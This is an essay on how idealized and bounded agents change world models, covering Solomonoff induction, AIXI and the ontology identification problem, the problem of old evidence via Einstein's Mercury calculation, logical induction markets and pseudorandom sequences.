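Each of the six observations has the same effect on the odds, which pass even at the sixth. The agent now favours a model with different kinds of things in it, and it got there only by conditionalizing.

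This agent also satisfies the premises of the argument for a sharp line between observation and computation. It has a fixed prior and one observation channel, and because it is logically omniscient, its working credences are exactly the ones its prior specifies. Its credences therefore change only through conditionalizing, never through computing. It also had the new model among its hypotheses from the beginning, although whether this rules out awareness growth entirely is a harder question, discussed later.

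A Solomonoff agent is uncertain about both states and models, the two kinds of uncertainty de Blanc distinguished, but the full set of states across all its models never changes. One might conclude that it never undergoes an ontology shift and only changes which ontology it favours.

Even on that view, the number six depends on the choice of universal machine. A different machine might run the new model from a 10-bit program and need 14 bits for the old one. An agent using that machine would favour the new model by 16 to 1 before seeing anything. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach point out that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed extra program, so a model's program lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant. But as Sterkenburg notes, that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of machines. Choosing a machine is rather like choosing one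 of Carnap's languages, in that the choice affects when the agent changes its mind, even though evidence doesn't dictate it.

### Programs that agree on every observation

Conditionalization changes the odds between two programs only if their predictions differ for some observation. Suppose one program simulates our physics directly, and another simulates a universe with different laws, in which somebody has built a computer that simulates our physics. If both output the same bits, every observation has the same effect on both weights. If the first program is 10 bits long and the second is 14, the odds will still be 16 to 1 in favor of the first after a million observations.

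These programs describe worlds that contain different things, and the agent's opinion about which description is right depends only on the programs' lengths. No observation would change that opinion, and no calculation would either, since the agent already knows everything that follows from each program. So this uncertainty is neither empirical nor logical, and belongs with the questions that an agent can't settle by either method.

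Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem to Quine and work out when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must make the observables independent once its value is known. Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if someone could also work out the value of hers from either observable alone.

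Temperature is their standard example. If a gas has settled to an even temperature, someone who knows that temperature learns nothing about the molecules in one region by studying those in another, well-separated region. She can also work out the temperature from either region.

The condition is sufficient because anything the two observables share has to pass through Bob's variable. Alice can work out her variable from either observable, so they share it, and Bob's variable must fix its value. The condition is also necessary because Bob might use either observable as his hidden variable. If Alice couldn't work out her variable from each one alone, she would have no guarantee that Bob's variable fixes its value.

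This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a particular temperature. For a gas at an even temperature, any quantum model that meets the conditions must contain the temperature in some form, even if it doesn't include atoms. The two models may also give different predictions for other observations, as an old and a new physics usually would. But the result guarantees only that a translation exists, without supplying it, and only for concepts that meet the condition.

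Even a program that describes diamonds may do so in a form nobody could recognize. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that designers know what a program's output means, because it has to match the signal from the agent's webcam, but that no general rule translates the program's internal workings into statements about carbon. In his most extreme example, a program predicts the webcam signal well because it simulates a universe where an advanced civilization evolves, and gives that civilization a motive to work out the next bit from the earlier ones. To find out how much diamond is near the webcam, someone would have to locate the civilization, decode its thoughts, find its concept of diamond (if it has one) and hope that it had already calculated the amount.

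A Solomonoff agent uses only the length of each program and the bits it outputs. A pure predictor of this kind may not have a world model in the sense that ontology shifts require, which is a description whose parts the agent uses to predict and evaluate. When we say that the agent came to favour a new ontology at the sixth observation, we are describing our own interpretation of the program.

### Worlds that the prior leaves out

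An agent that starts with every computable hypothesis also leaves out the uncomputable ones. The world might follow laws that no program can reproduce, and Sterkenburg considers computability a substantive assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

*Embedded Agency* suggests a more modest reading, in which the agent assumes only that the predictors it is compared with are computable. Whatever the world is like, the agent's total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. In the worked example, the agent gives any sequence of observations, however long, at least $2^{-14}$ times the probability that the 14-bit model gives it.

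But this guarantee covers only predictions. If the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses, the agent's credences may oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be badly wrong. For example, a much simpler agent might have only two hypotheses about a fair coin, one giving heads a chance of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the agent switches between favouring one hypothesis and the other infinitely often. A Solomonoff agent wouldn't have this trouble with a fair coin, which is one of its hypotheses, but it might with an uncomputable world. It could keep changing its favoured ontology forever while conditionalizing correctly every time.

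The prior leaves out the agent's own world. No computer can simulate a world that contains a Solomonoff agent, because the simulation would have to reproduce the agent's uncomputable predictions. Limiting the agent's computation doesn't help much. Soares considers an agent whose hypotheses are programs below a certain length that take at most $t$ steps per turn. Running all of them takes the agent more than $t$ steps per turn, so a program that simulated its world would also need more than $t$ steps. The agent therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

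The prior could include some uncomputable hypotheses, but Sterkenburg shows that versions of Putnam's argument also apply to these larger classes. So the claim that a Solomonoff agent never needs a new hypothesis holds only for worlds that a program could reproduce and that don't contain the agent. In any other world, the agent can at best favour whichever of its programs matches the observations most closely, and that program may describe something very different from what is there.

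### AIXI and a universe made only of atoms

A Solomonoff agent only predicts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined its prior with a rule for choosing actions, and called the result AIXI. In each cycle AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, a number received through its input channel. Its hypotheses are programs that take the history of actions and output the observations and rewards that follow. In Soares's simplified description, AIXI considers every sequence of actions up to some fixed length and calculates the expected reward of each by averaging over the programs that fit its history. It performs the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

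AIXI may never favour the correct environment, even though its prior includes every computable one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, which makes the agent nearly certain that it will never get any reward again if it departs from a particular policy. If that policy yields reasonably high reward, AIXI follows it forever and never discovers that this belief is false. If the policy excludes looking through microscopes, the agent will never see what a microscope would have shown it.

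The reward is part of what AIXI observes, so its goal stays defined whichever program it favours. For the same reason, its goal can't be about diamonds themselves rather than pictures of diamonds or rewards for making them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a much more general class of utility functions, but these are still functions of the agent's history of actions and observations. A later section compares such goals with goals about the outside world.

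Yudkowsky invented AIXI-atomic to see what would happen if someone gave this kind of agent a goal about actual diamonds. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they limit its hypotheses to simulated universes of indivisible classical atoms. In every simulation, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that bond to exactly four others of the same type. All the hypotheses use this format, so the function can evaluate every future the agent considers. A fixed rule translates the simulated light that reaches the simulated webcam into predictions about the real webcam.

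The agent then sees the results of some quantum experiments. It rules out the atomic universes that don't fit them, but its hypotheses include no quantum universes. Yudkowsky predicts that the simplest surviving hypothesis will be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but there is little reason to expect it to make many diamonds in our universe.

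AIXI-atomic has kept its ontology and changed only its beliefs about how the classical atoms are arranged. A human physicist with the same data would have stopped believing in classical atoms. Conditionalization replaced the favoured ontology in the 16-to-1 example but preserved it here, so knowing that an agent has only conditionalized doesn't tell us whether its ontology has changed.

The example also shows that a prior can cover nearly every pattern of observations with only one ontology. Classical atoms can form a computer, and a large enough computer can produce any computable sequence. So AIXI-atomic can learn to predict almost anything that a Solomonoff agent can, if the limit on the size of its simulations is high enough. Whether it started with "every hypothesis" depends on whether a hypothesis is a set of predictions or an account of what exists.

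Yudkowsky also compares AIXI-atomic with an agent that does believe in universes made of quarks but gives all of them the same utility, much like the diamond machine whose utility function returns zero whenever it finds no carbon atoms. These two agents behave identically. Suppose the second agent gives quark universes a credence of 0.999999, with a utility of 0 whatever it does. In the remaining one-in-a-million case the universe is atomic, and action A would make 5 diamonds while action B would make 3. The expected utilities are 0.000005 for A and 0.000003 for B, so the agent chooses A. AIXI-atomic gives all its credence to atomic universes, so it gets 5 and 3, and also chooses A. (This assumes that no action can affect which sort of universe it is.)

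Only one of these agents has learned that the world contains quarks. A classification of what they learned has to treat them differently, even though their behavior is indistinguishable.

The designers presumably wanted an agent that would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this "utility rebinding" and wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it. A reader of his page objected that the difficulty arises only because the toy example leads designers to specify diamonds directly in the agent's own format. The reader argued that if a machine learned from its perceptions what the word "programmer" refers to, it could use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics.

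This criticism of AIXI-atomic as a design seems fair, and hardly anyone would build a machine that way. But the same reader accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and one can state it without assuming a hand-written format.

### Finding diamonds inside a program

Soares states it by starting from the score that AIXI maximizes:

$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)} R_M(A)$$

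Here $M$ ranges over all programs that might be the agent's environment, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ receives in environment $M$. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this sum as a measure of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper limit of the measure and that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

We would have to replace $R_M(A)$ with the amount of diamond in $M$ to score agents by the diamonds they make. Soares defines this amount as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But an environment in the sum consists only of a program $M$ and a history $h$ of observations and actions, and neither is written in terms of carbon atoms. So we need a function $D(M,h)$ that takes any program and history and returns the amount of diamond. Soares calls the problem of interpreting programs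 in this way "ontology identification".

He thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases. In a quantum model, for example, $D$ would have to find something like atoms even though they are not among the model's basic objects. It would also have to work on models that use physics nobody has thought of yet.

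One of Yudkowsky's proposals is to write the hypotheses in a more readable language, such as networks of causes and effects, that can still produce any computable sequence of observations. The most successful hypothesis might then contain diamonds as category 803,844. The designers would still have to find that category, perhaps by searching for things that bond to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The more readable language would probably make $D$ easier to write. But whoever chooses the language also chooses which ontologies the agent can easily express, a milder version of what AIXI-atomic's designers did.

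Ontology identification is a problem even for an agent that only conditionalizes. The 14-bit model was in the prior from the beginning, so $D$ had to return an answer for it even then. With a universal prior, the agent never has to add a model, but somebody still has to work out what the goal means in every model it starts with.

### One large model instead of many

De Blanc's idea of merging an agent's models into one large model is easy to carry out for a Solomonoff agent. *Embedded Agency* describes Solomonoff's prior as the output of a universal machine fed a series of coin tosses. On this description, the agent has one model, the machine, and is unsure only about the tosses. The 10-bit and 14-bit programs are two ways the tosses might begin, with probabilities $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-14}$. The switch at the sixth observation is then a change of mind about the state of the world within that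 model, like deciding that a stone is diamond and not glass.

So whether the agent has had an ontology shift depends on whether we call the two programs two models or two possible states of one model. The agent's credences and predictions are the same either way.

After the merger, the agent's goal must assign a utility to every state of the large model. De Blanc proposed specifying utilities for only some of the states and having the agent generalize to the rest. In his example of an ontological crisis, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then discovers that there are five. The merged model would have nine states, four for the short corridor and five for the long one. The original goal gives a utility of 1 to the last position in the short corridor and 0 to the other three. It doesn't define utilities for the five long-corridor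 states, so the agent would have to generalize to them.

It seems obvious that the agent should go to the end of the long corridor, though de Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, one could also say it should stop one step short, in the fourth position. Both answers are consistent with every utility the programmer specified. The agent's credences don't favour either, because they concern the corridor's length, not which part of it is worth reaching. The merger therefore needs a rule for extending the goal, and conditionalization doesn't provide one.

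De Blanc also suggested that programmers could specify the utilities for one ontology and have them automatically translated into all the others before turning the agent on. The agent would then never need to restate its goal. But for a Solomonoff agent, the other ontologies include every program, so the translation would have to solve Soares's problem completely and in advance.

Suppose nobody does this, and the agent in the 16-to-1 example has utilities only for states of the old model. Even before the first observation, it gives a credence of about 0.06 to states with no assigned utility, so strictly speaking the expected utility of its actions is undefined. It could leave these states out of the calculation, which might do little harm while their total credence is small. After ten observations, they have 87% of the agent's credence. If the agent still leaves them out, it behaves like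 AIXI-atomic and plans only for the worlds in which the old model is right.

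## Agents that have not worked out the consequences of what they believe

A Solomonoff agent never changes its mind just by thinking, because it has already drawn every consequence of its hypotheses. Real agents have not worked out everything that follows from what they believe. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of an offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic that everybody accepts, but hardly anyone would win the money.

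An agent can't avoid this sort of ignorance by being careful. An agent with opinions about only 50 logically independent statements would need a credence for each of the $2^{50}$ combinations of true and false, which is more than a thousand trillion numbers. A bounded agent has to store something much smaller and work out the rest as needed. Its credences therefore change as it reasons, even if it observes nothing, and some of these changes may replace one world model with another.

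### Credences that change through thought alone

The usual argument that credences should obey the laws of probability appeals to betting. Suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.5 to "181 divides 82,717", and so thinks 50p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. A bookmaker who buys the ticket from her is certain to gain 50p, because 181 does divide 82,717. Ian Hacking pointed out in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the bookmaker can know this in advance only if he has done a division that she hasn't.

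Hacking therefore made the axioms depend on what the person knows. She must be certain of a statement once she knows it is true. If she knows that two statements exclude each other, her credence that one of them is true must be the sum of her credences in each. But she can know $A$, and know that $A$ implies $B$, without having inferred $B$, and until she infers it, the axioms don't require her to be certain of $B$. They allow her credence of 0.5 until she does the division.

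These rules permit ignorance of logic, but they give little guidance about which credences are reasonable before someone proves an implication. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make this complaint in *Logical Induction* about the whole approach of relaxing the axioms until there is a proof.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that changes through thought alone, and applied it to chess. Neither player has hidden information, and Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Two players who had worked out every consequence of the rules would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. An actual player may give herself a 0.7 chance of winning because she is a pawn ahead, then look three moves further, see that she is about to lose her queen, and lower her estimate to 0.2,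 although the position has not changed. Good also thought of a chess program's look-ahead as a calculation that keeps revising a probability.

### What Einstein learned about Mercury

Einstein's confidence in general relativity is the most discussed case of a credence that rose without new evidence. In Newton's theory, a single planet orbiting the Sun would retrace the same ellipse forever. But the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun advances by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) even after allowing for the pull of the other planets. Urbain Le Verrier reported an anomaly in 1859, and Simon Newcomb calculated the figure of 43 in 1882.

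Einstein did his calculation in November 1915. In a modern version, $u$ is 1 divided by the planet's distance from the Sun and $\varphi$ is the angle through which it has travelled. General relativity gives

$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u = \frac{GM}{h^2} + \frac{3GM}{c^2}u^2$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light and $h$ the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass. Newton's theory gives the same equation without the last term. In that case $u$ rises and falls once in each full turn, and the orbit closes. The last term makes the rise and fall slightly slower. If $u$ departs from its average value $u_0$ by a small amount $w$, then

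$$\frac{d^2w}{d\varphi^2} + \left(1 - \frac{6GMu_0}{c^2}\right)w = 0$$

so the planet has to go a little beyond a full turn before it is closest to the Sun again. For an orbit with average radius $a$ and eccentricity $e$, the extra angle is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

Mercury's orbit has an average radius of 57.9 million kilometres and an eccentricity of 0.206, so general relativity predicts that its perihelion advances by 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, for a total of 43 arcseconds.

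Einstein couldn't have taken this result for granted. In 1913 he and Michele Besso had done the corresponding calculation for an earlier version of the theory, and it gave only 18.

Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians have no room for what happened in 1915. On the standard account, as Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, states it, evidence $E$ confirms a theory $T$ for a person if and only if her credence in $T$ given $E$ is higher than her credence in $T$. But Einstein was already certain of the anomaly. If $Cr(E) = 1$, then

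$$Cr(T \mid E) = \frac{Cr(T \text{ and } E)}{Cr(E)} = \frac{Cr(T)}{1} = Cr(T)$$

and the evidence can't confirm anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answered in 1983 that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory entails the anomaly. Suppose that before the calculation he gives the theory a credence of 0.2. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it entails the anomaly if it is true, and a 0.2 chance if it is false. His credences are then:

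| | Entails the anomaly | Doesn't entail it |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity is true | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| General relativity is false | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The calculation eliminates the right-hand column. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.28, so his credence in the theory rises to 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43. If the calculation had given 18 again, it would have eliminated the left-hand column instead, and his credence would have fallen to 0.08/0.72, or about 0.11.

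To allow for this, Garber added "$T$ entails $E$" to the agent's language as a sentence with no internal structure. The agent can then be unsure of it, as he can be unsure whether a stone will scratch quartz. Garber required only that the sentence support the inference from $T$ to $E$, so that an agent certain of both $T$ and "$T$ entails $E$" is also certain of $E$.

Apart from its reliance on written calculations, Einstein's discovery was as purely logical as any in the history of science. On Garber's account, he conditionalized on it. So a change of credence can follow the Bayesian rule without being empirical.

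### Objections and repairs

Garber showed that learning about an entailment can raise a credence, not that it should. If we swap the two conditional chances, so that the theory is more likely to entail the anomaly if the theory is false, the same calculation lowers Einstein's credence from 0.2 to about 0.08. Garber's requirements allow this, though it would be a strange way to think about evidence.

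Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, tried to justify the rise by combining Garber's idea with Colin Howson's earlier suggestion to consider the credences the scientist would have had without knowing the evidence. To see how this might help, suppose that, setting aside what he knows about Mercury, Einstein gives a 0.2 chance that his theory entails the anomaly, whether or not the theory is true. If the theory is true and entails the anomaly, the anomaly is certain. If the theory is true but doesn't entail the anomaly, he gives the anomaly a 1/6 chance, since something else might cause it. If the theory is false, what it entails has no bearing on how Mercury moves.

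Now he takes the anomaly into account. If the theory is true, the chance that it entails the anomaly becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times \frac{1}{6}} = 0.6$$

while if the theory is false, the chance stays at 0.2. These are the figures in the table. Some critics reply that the historical Einstein did know about the anomaly, so credences he would have had without that knowledge can't explain why he changed his mind. This seems right if those credences are supposed to be the ones that changed. Here, though, they only explain why 0.6 and 0.2 are sensible numbers for someone who already knows about Mercury.

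In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) dropped the requirement that the theory entail the evidence, and required only that the theory explain it. They considered four cases, depending on whether the new theory explains the evidence and whether its main competitor does. Roughly, they assumed that the theory is more probable in either case where it explains the evidence than in either case where it doesn't. It follows that learning that the theory explains the evidence must raise the theory's probability, whether or not the competitor explains it too. Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's original answer for the sake of argument, but calls the two repairs from 2015 "either unsound or under-motivated".

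Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, rejected the whole family of answers and argued that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. One reason for wanting something else is that Garber's answer can't explain why physicists today still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, since they are already certain of both the anomaly and the entailment. But that question is about what supports a theory. To classify a change of world model, we need to know what changed in 1915, and Garber's answer to that still looks good.

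Theories designed to fit known evidence raise a different difficulty. The LessWrong page *problem of old evidence* discusses a Dr. Bad, who designed his theory of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit. He knows from the start that his theory entails the orbit's anomaly, whereas Einstein had to discover this about his own theory. Defenders of simplicity-based priors reply that we can tell the theories apart by their length, since Einstein's is too short to have facts about Mercury hidden inside it. A Solomonoff agent would have had both theories from the start and would have updated on the anomaly when astronomers first reported it, so it would never need to count old evidence in favor of a new theory. That solves the problem for an agent with unlimited computation, but doesn't explain what a bounded agent should do when it finishes a derivation.

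Confirmation by old evidence can also depend on new observations. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we know. Le Verrier had attributed Mercury's anomaly to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, which astronomers spent decades failing to find. Someone who became more confident in general relativity because those searches failed was using old evidence about Mercury, but the failed searches were empirical findings.

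Garber's agent also remains unrealistic in one respect. It may not know what a physical theory entails, but it must recognize every truth of elementary logic in its language, meaning every sentence that is true however one assigns "true" and "false" to the simple sentences. With 50 simple sentences, there are $2^{50}$ such assignments to check. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* suggests a different model, in which the agent's beliefs are split into fragments, much like the separate belief systems that Stalnaker could use to explain calculation.

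### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction is an attempt to describe how an agent's credences should change while it is still calculating, without assuming that it already knows elementary logic. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's credences as prices in a market. A share in each sentence of a formal language is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent's credence in a sentence on day $n$ is 0.3, anyone may buy the share from the agent or sell it to the agent for 30 cents that day. Meanwhile, a deductive process slowly publishes theorems.

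A trader is a strategy that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if a program can generate its orders in polynomial time, meaning the time needed for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

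Before anyone knows which sentences are true, the definition values a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects words such as "and" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, their prices would measure provability, and a sentence that nobody can ever prove should cost nothing. Under the actual definition, such a sentence can keep a positive price, and the prices of a sentence and its negation can still add up to \$1.

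Suppose the deductive process has established that a certain program outputs only one number, but the agent prices "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" at 80 cents each. A trader sells the agent one share in each for \$1.60. At most one share will pay out \$1, so the trader gains at least 60 cents. One such mistake does no lasting harm, but if the agent made it about a new program every day, the trader's winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid this mistake, even before it can run the programs.

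Similarly, suppose the agent keeps selling shares in "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" for 5 cents each. About one share in ten pays \$1, so a trader who buys them all makes 5 cents per share on average. If there is no efficient way to predict the later digits, no trader can keep making money at prices near 10 cents, and a logical inductor's prices approach 10 cents as $n$ increases.

The algorithm that achieves this lists all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into a single trading firm. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm could gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the firm would buy a share at 40 cents, the algorithm tries a higher price, and if the firm would sell, it tries a lower one. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the shares at once.

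This guarantees very little about any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the good properties hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds)" or only in the limit, and call the algorithm impractical. They also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Suppose the agent abandons one theory of matter for another on day 1,000. The theory of logical induction allows almost any credences on that day, so we can't use it to judge whether this change was a reasonable response to a derivation.

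In the limit, the prices do satisfy the ordinary laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of \$1. The bounded agent approaches logical omniscience but does not reach it at any finite time.

### Observation reports in the same market

*Logical Induction* deals only with logical uncertainty, although it acknowledges that reasoners in practice usually face empirical uncertainty too. But the market could handle empirical uncertainty just as well. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, states that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The sentences such a process publishes need not all be mathematical theorems.

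We could therefore give the language new symbols for a thermometer's readings, and let the process publish "the thermometer read 21 degrees on day 40" among its results about prime numbers. Traders would buy and sell shares in future readings as they do with digits of pi. (Strictly, the definition requires that a computer could generate the whole sequence of published sentences. For readings from nature, this is the assumption about the world that a Solomonoff agent also makes.)

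Once the reports are in the list, the agent treats both kinds of sentence the same way. A new theorem and a new thermometer reading each rule out some assignments of "true" and "false", and the prices adjust. Prices can also change on a day when nothing relevant arrives, because some trader has found a new pattern. Someone who saw only the prices could not reliably tell which of these had caused a change.

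The mechanism seems to ignore the distinction between empirical and logical uncertainty rather than remove it. If the same agent ran with the same axioms in a colder world, the results about prime numbers would appear on the same days as before, but the temperature reports would be different. Anyone who knows how the deductive process works can use this comparison to sort the sentences into empirical and logical ones. The agent could also label each sentence with its source, but it doesn't need the labels to assign probabilities.

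These labels would follow the arrival criterion. A digit of pi photographed from a textbook would count as an observation, like the digit on the calculator, even though that digit of pi follows from the agent's axioms.

### Whether a bounded agent makes only logical discoveries

Some bounded agents approximate a Solomonoff agent by running programs in order of length, each for a limited time, and keeping those that predict well. The Solomonoff agent's hypotheses already include every computable model, so one could argue that its approximation never acquires a new one either. On this view, the approximation only works out what its prior and data already implied, so its ontology shifts are purely logical discoveries.

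This argument goes further than the literature on bounded agents usually does. *Embedded Agency* lists logical uncertainty and ontological crises as separate open problems. It also notes that an agent smaller than its world can't store even one fully correct hypothesis about it, and so has to make updates that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework. But those updates aren't necessarily deductions.

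The argument does fit some agents. Suppose an agent believes that gases consist of molecules that obey Newton's laws, and treats temperature as a further basic property of gases. It considers $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a cubic box of side $L$. A molecule moving at speed $v_x$ towards one wall transfers momentum $2mv_x$ when it bounces, and returns after a time $2L/v_x$, so it exerts an average force of $mv_x^2/L$. The agent adds up the forces and divides by the wall's area to get the pressure $p$. The molecules move equally in all three directions, so the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average of $v^2$. For a box of volume $V$, this gives

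$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3}N \times (\text{mean kinetic energy})$$

The agent also knows from past measurements that $pV = NkT$, where $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero and $k$ is a constant. The mean kinetic energy must therefore be $\frac{3}{2}kT$, or about $6.2 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 27 degrees Celsius.

The agent needed no new observation for this. It can now stop treating a gas's temperature as a separate basic property. That changes the kinds of states in its world model, even though everything in the new model followed from the old one. If de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent had started with these beliefs, it could have used algebra to work out what its goal meant in terms of molecules.

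An agent who thinks that heat is a fluid, as many eighteenth-century chemists did, is in a different position. The chemists named this fluid caloric and thought that it flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Their beliefs about caloric didn't entail that heat is the motion of molecules, and some of them contradicted it, so a chemist could not have reached the kinetic theory just by working out the consequences of those beliefs.

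A defender of the argument could reply that the chemist's stated theory isn't his real starting point. Perhaps his brain roughly approximates a universal prior, and the kinetic theory follows from that prior together with everything he has seen. But then the data are among the premises, and they may provide most of the support for the kinetic theory. In the earlier example, the old model needs 10 bits and the new one needs 14. Suppose a bounded agent has run only the 10-bit program when it makes ten observations. It then runs the 14-bit program, compares the two, and gives the new model a credence of 0.87. If it had run both programs before observing anything, its credence in the new model at that point would have been 0.06.

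The agent saw nothing new on the evening of the shift, so the arrival criterion counts that step as logical. But even with unlimited computation, the agent would have needed several of its earlier observations before it favoured the new model. Calling the shift "only" a logical discovery describes its last step but omits the measurements it also depended on.

The reply also relies on a very loose sense of what a prior implies. No program can compute a Solomonoff agent's credences exactly. An approximation improves as it runs more programs for longer, but there is no way to tell how close it is, because a short program that hasn't finished running may yet fit the data. So the chemist couldn't work out what his supposed prior implied by any finite calculation. And someone who has a procedure that would eventually produce a theory already has the theory only in a weak sense. Anyone able to list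 every string of letters, shortest first, would eventually write out the kinetic theory, but we don't normally say that such a person has already thought of it.

### Sequences that only look random

An outside observer can classify the cases of caloric and molecules fairly easily, but the agent may be unable to tell whether it faces an empirical or a logical question, even about something as simple as a sequence of bits.

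Imagine that a box sends an agent one bit at a time. It may be a coin box, which tosses a fair coin for each bit. Or it may be a program box, containing a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, or seed, into a long string that looks random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. Let $G$ turn a seed $s$ of $k$ bits into a string of $n$ bits, and let $u$ be a truly random string of $n$ bits. Then $G$ is a pseudorandom generator if, for every efficient test $D$ that answers 1 or 0,

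$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\big| < \text{negl}(k)$$

where $\text{negl}(k)$ shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $k$. In other words, no efficient test can tell the two kinds of string apart noticeably better than chance. It also follows that no efficient method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

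Suppose the agent knows the generator but not the seed, which is 128 bits long, and has received 1,000 bits. With unlimited computation, it could try every seed. If the bits came from coin tosses, the chance that some seed would reproduce them is at most $2^{128}/2^{1000}$, or $2^{-872}$, so the agent would almost certainly find out which box it had. If it had the program box, it could also work out the next bit. The question about bit 1,001 is logical for the program box, because the generator and the earlier bits settle the answer, but empirical for the coin box.

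An agent that could test a trillion seeds a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. If it starts with a credence of 0.5 that it has the coin box, its credence will still be about 0.5 after a thousand bits, and whichever box it has, it should assign probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1. A logical inductor would treat the two boxes alike for the same reason that it assigns probability 0.1 to each possible value of a late digit of pi. The boxes do differ, since anyone with the seed can predict every bit from one and none from the other, but the agent can't use that difference to classify its own uncertainty.

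Now a technician opens the box and reads out a seed that fits. The agent begins to think of the box as a mechanism rather than a source of chance events, which is a small ontology shift. It learned the seed by hearing it, so the discovery was empirical by the arrival criterion. But with unlimited computation, the agent could have found the seed itself and would have learned almost nothing from the technician.

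Natural mechanisms are probably easier to discover than ones a cryptographer has deliberately hidden, so this example can't show that ordinary scientists are often in the agent's position. Many physical systems are only partly unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues mention chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the exact state of such a system far ahead, but an observer with limited computation can still learn how often different states occur.

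### New kinds of things in a world with known rules

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* is mainly about measuring how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Finzi and colleagues call this quantity "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. Roughly, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the observer's computational limits. Time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to the observer. As a simple estimate of epiplexity, they plot a learner's prediction error during training and take the area between the curve and its final level.

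The distinction is between what an observer can learn and what looks like noise to it. Coin tosses and the output of a strong pseudorandom generator both count as noise for an observer without the seed. So this distinction doesn't match the one between empirical and logical uncertainty, and can't replace it.

The work is still useful here because it explains how an observer with limited computation can learn something from pure computation. By the classical measures of information, a deterministic process can add only a negligible amount. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short, so by the classical measures it learned almost nothing. But the result was a large network that played better than any person, and Finzi and colleagues take this to show that the classical measures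 assume an observer with unlimited computation.

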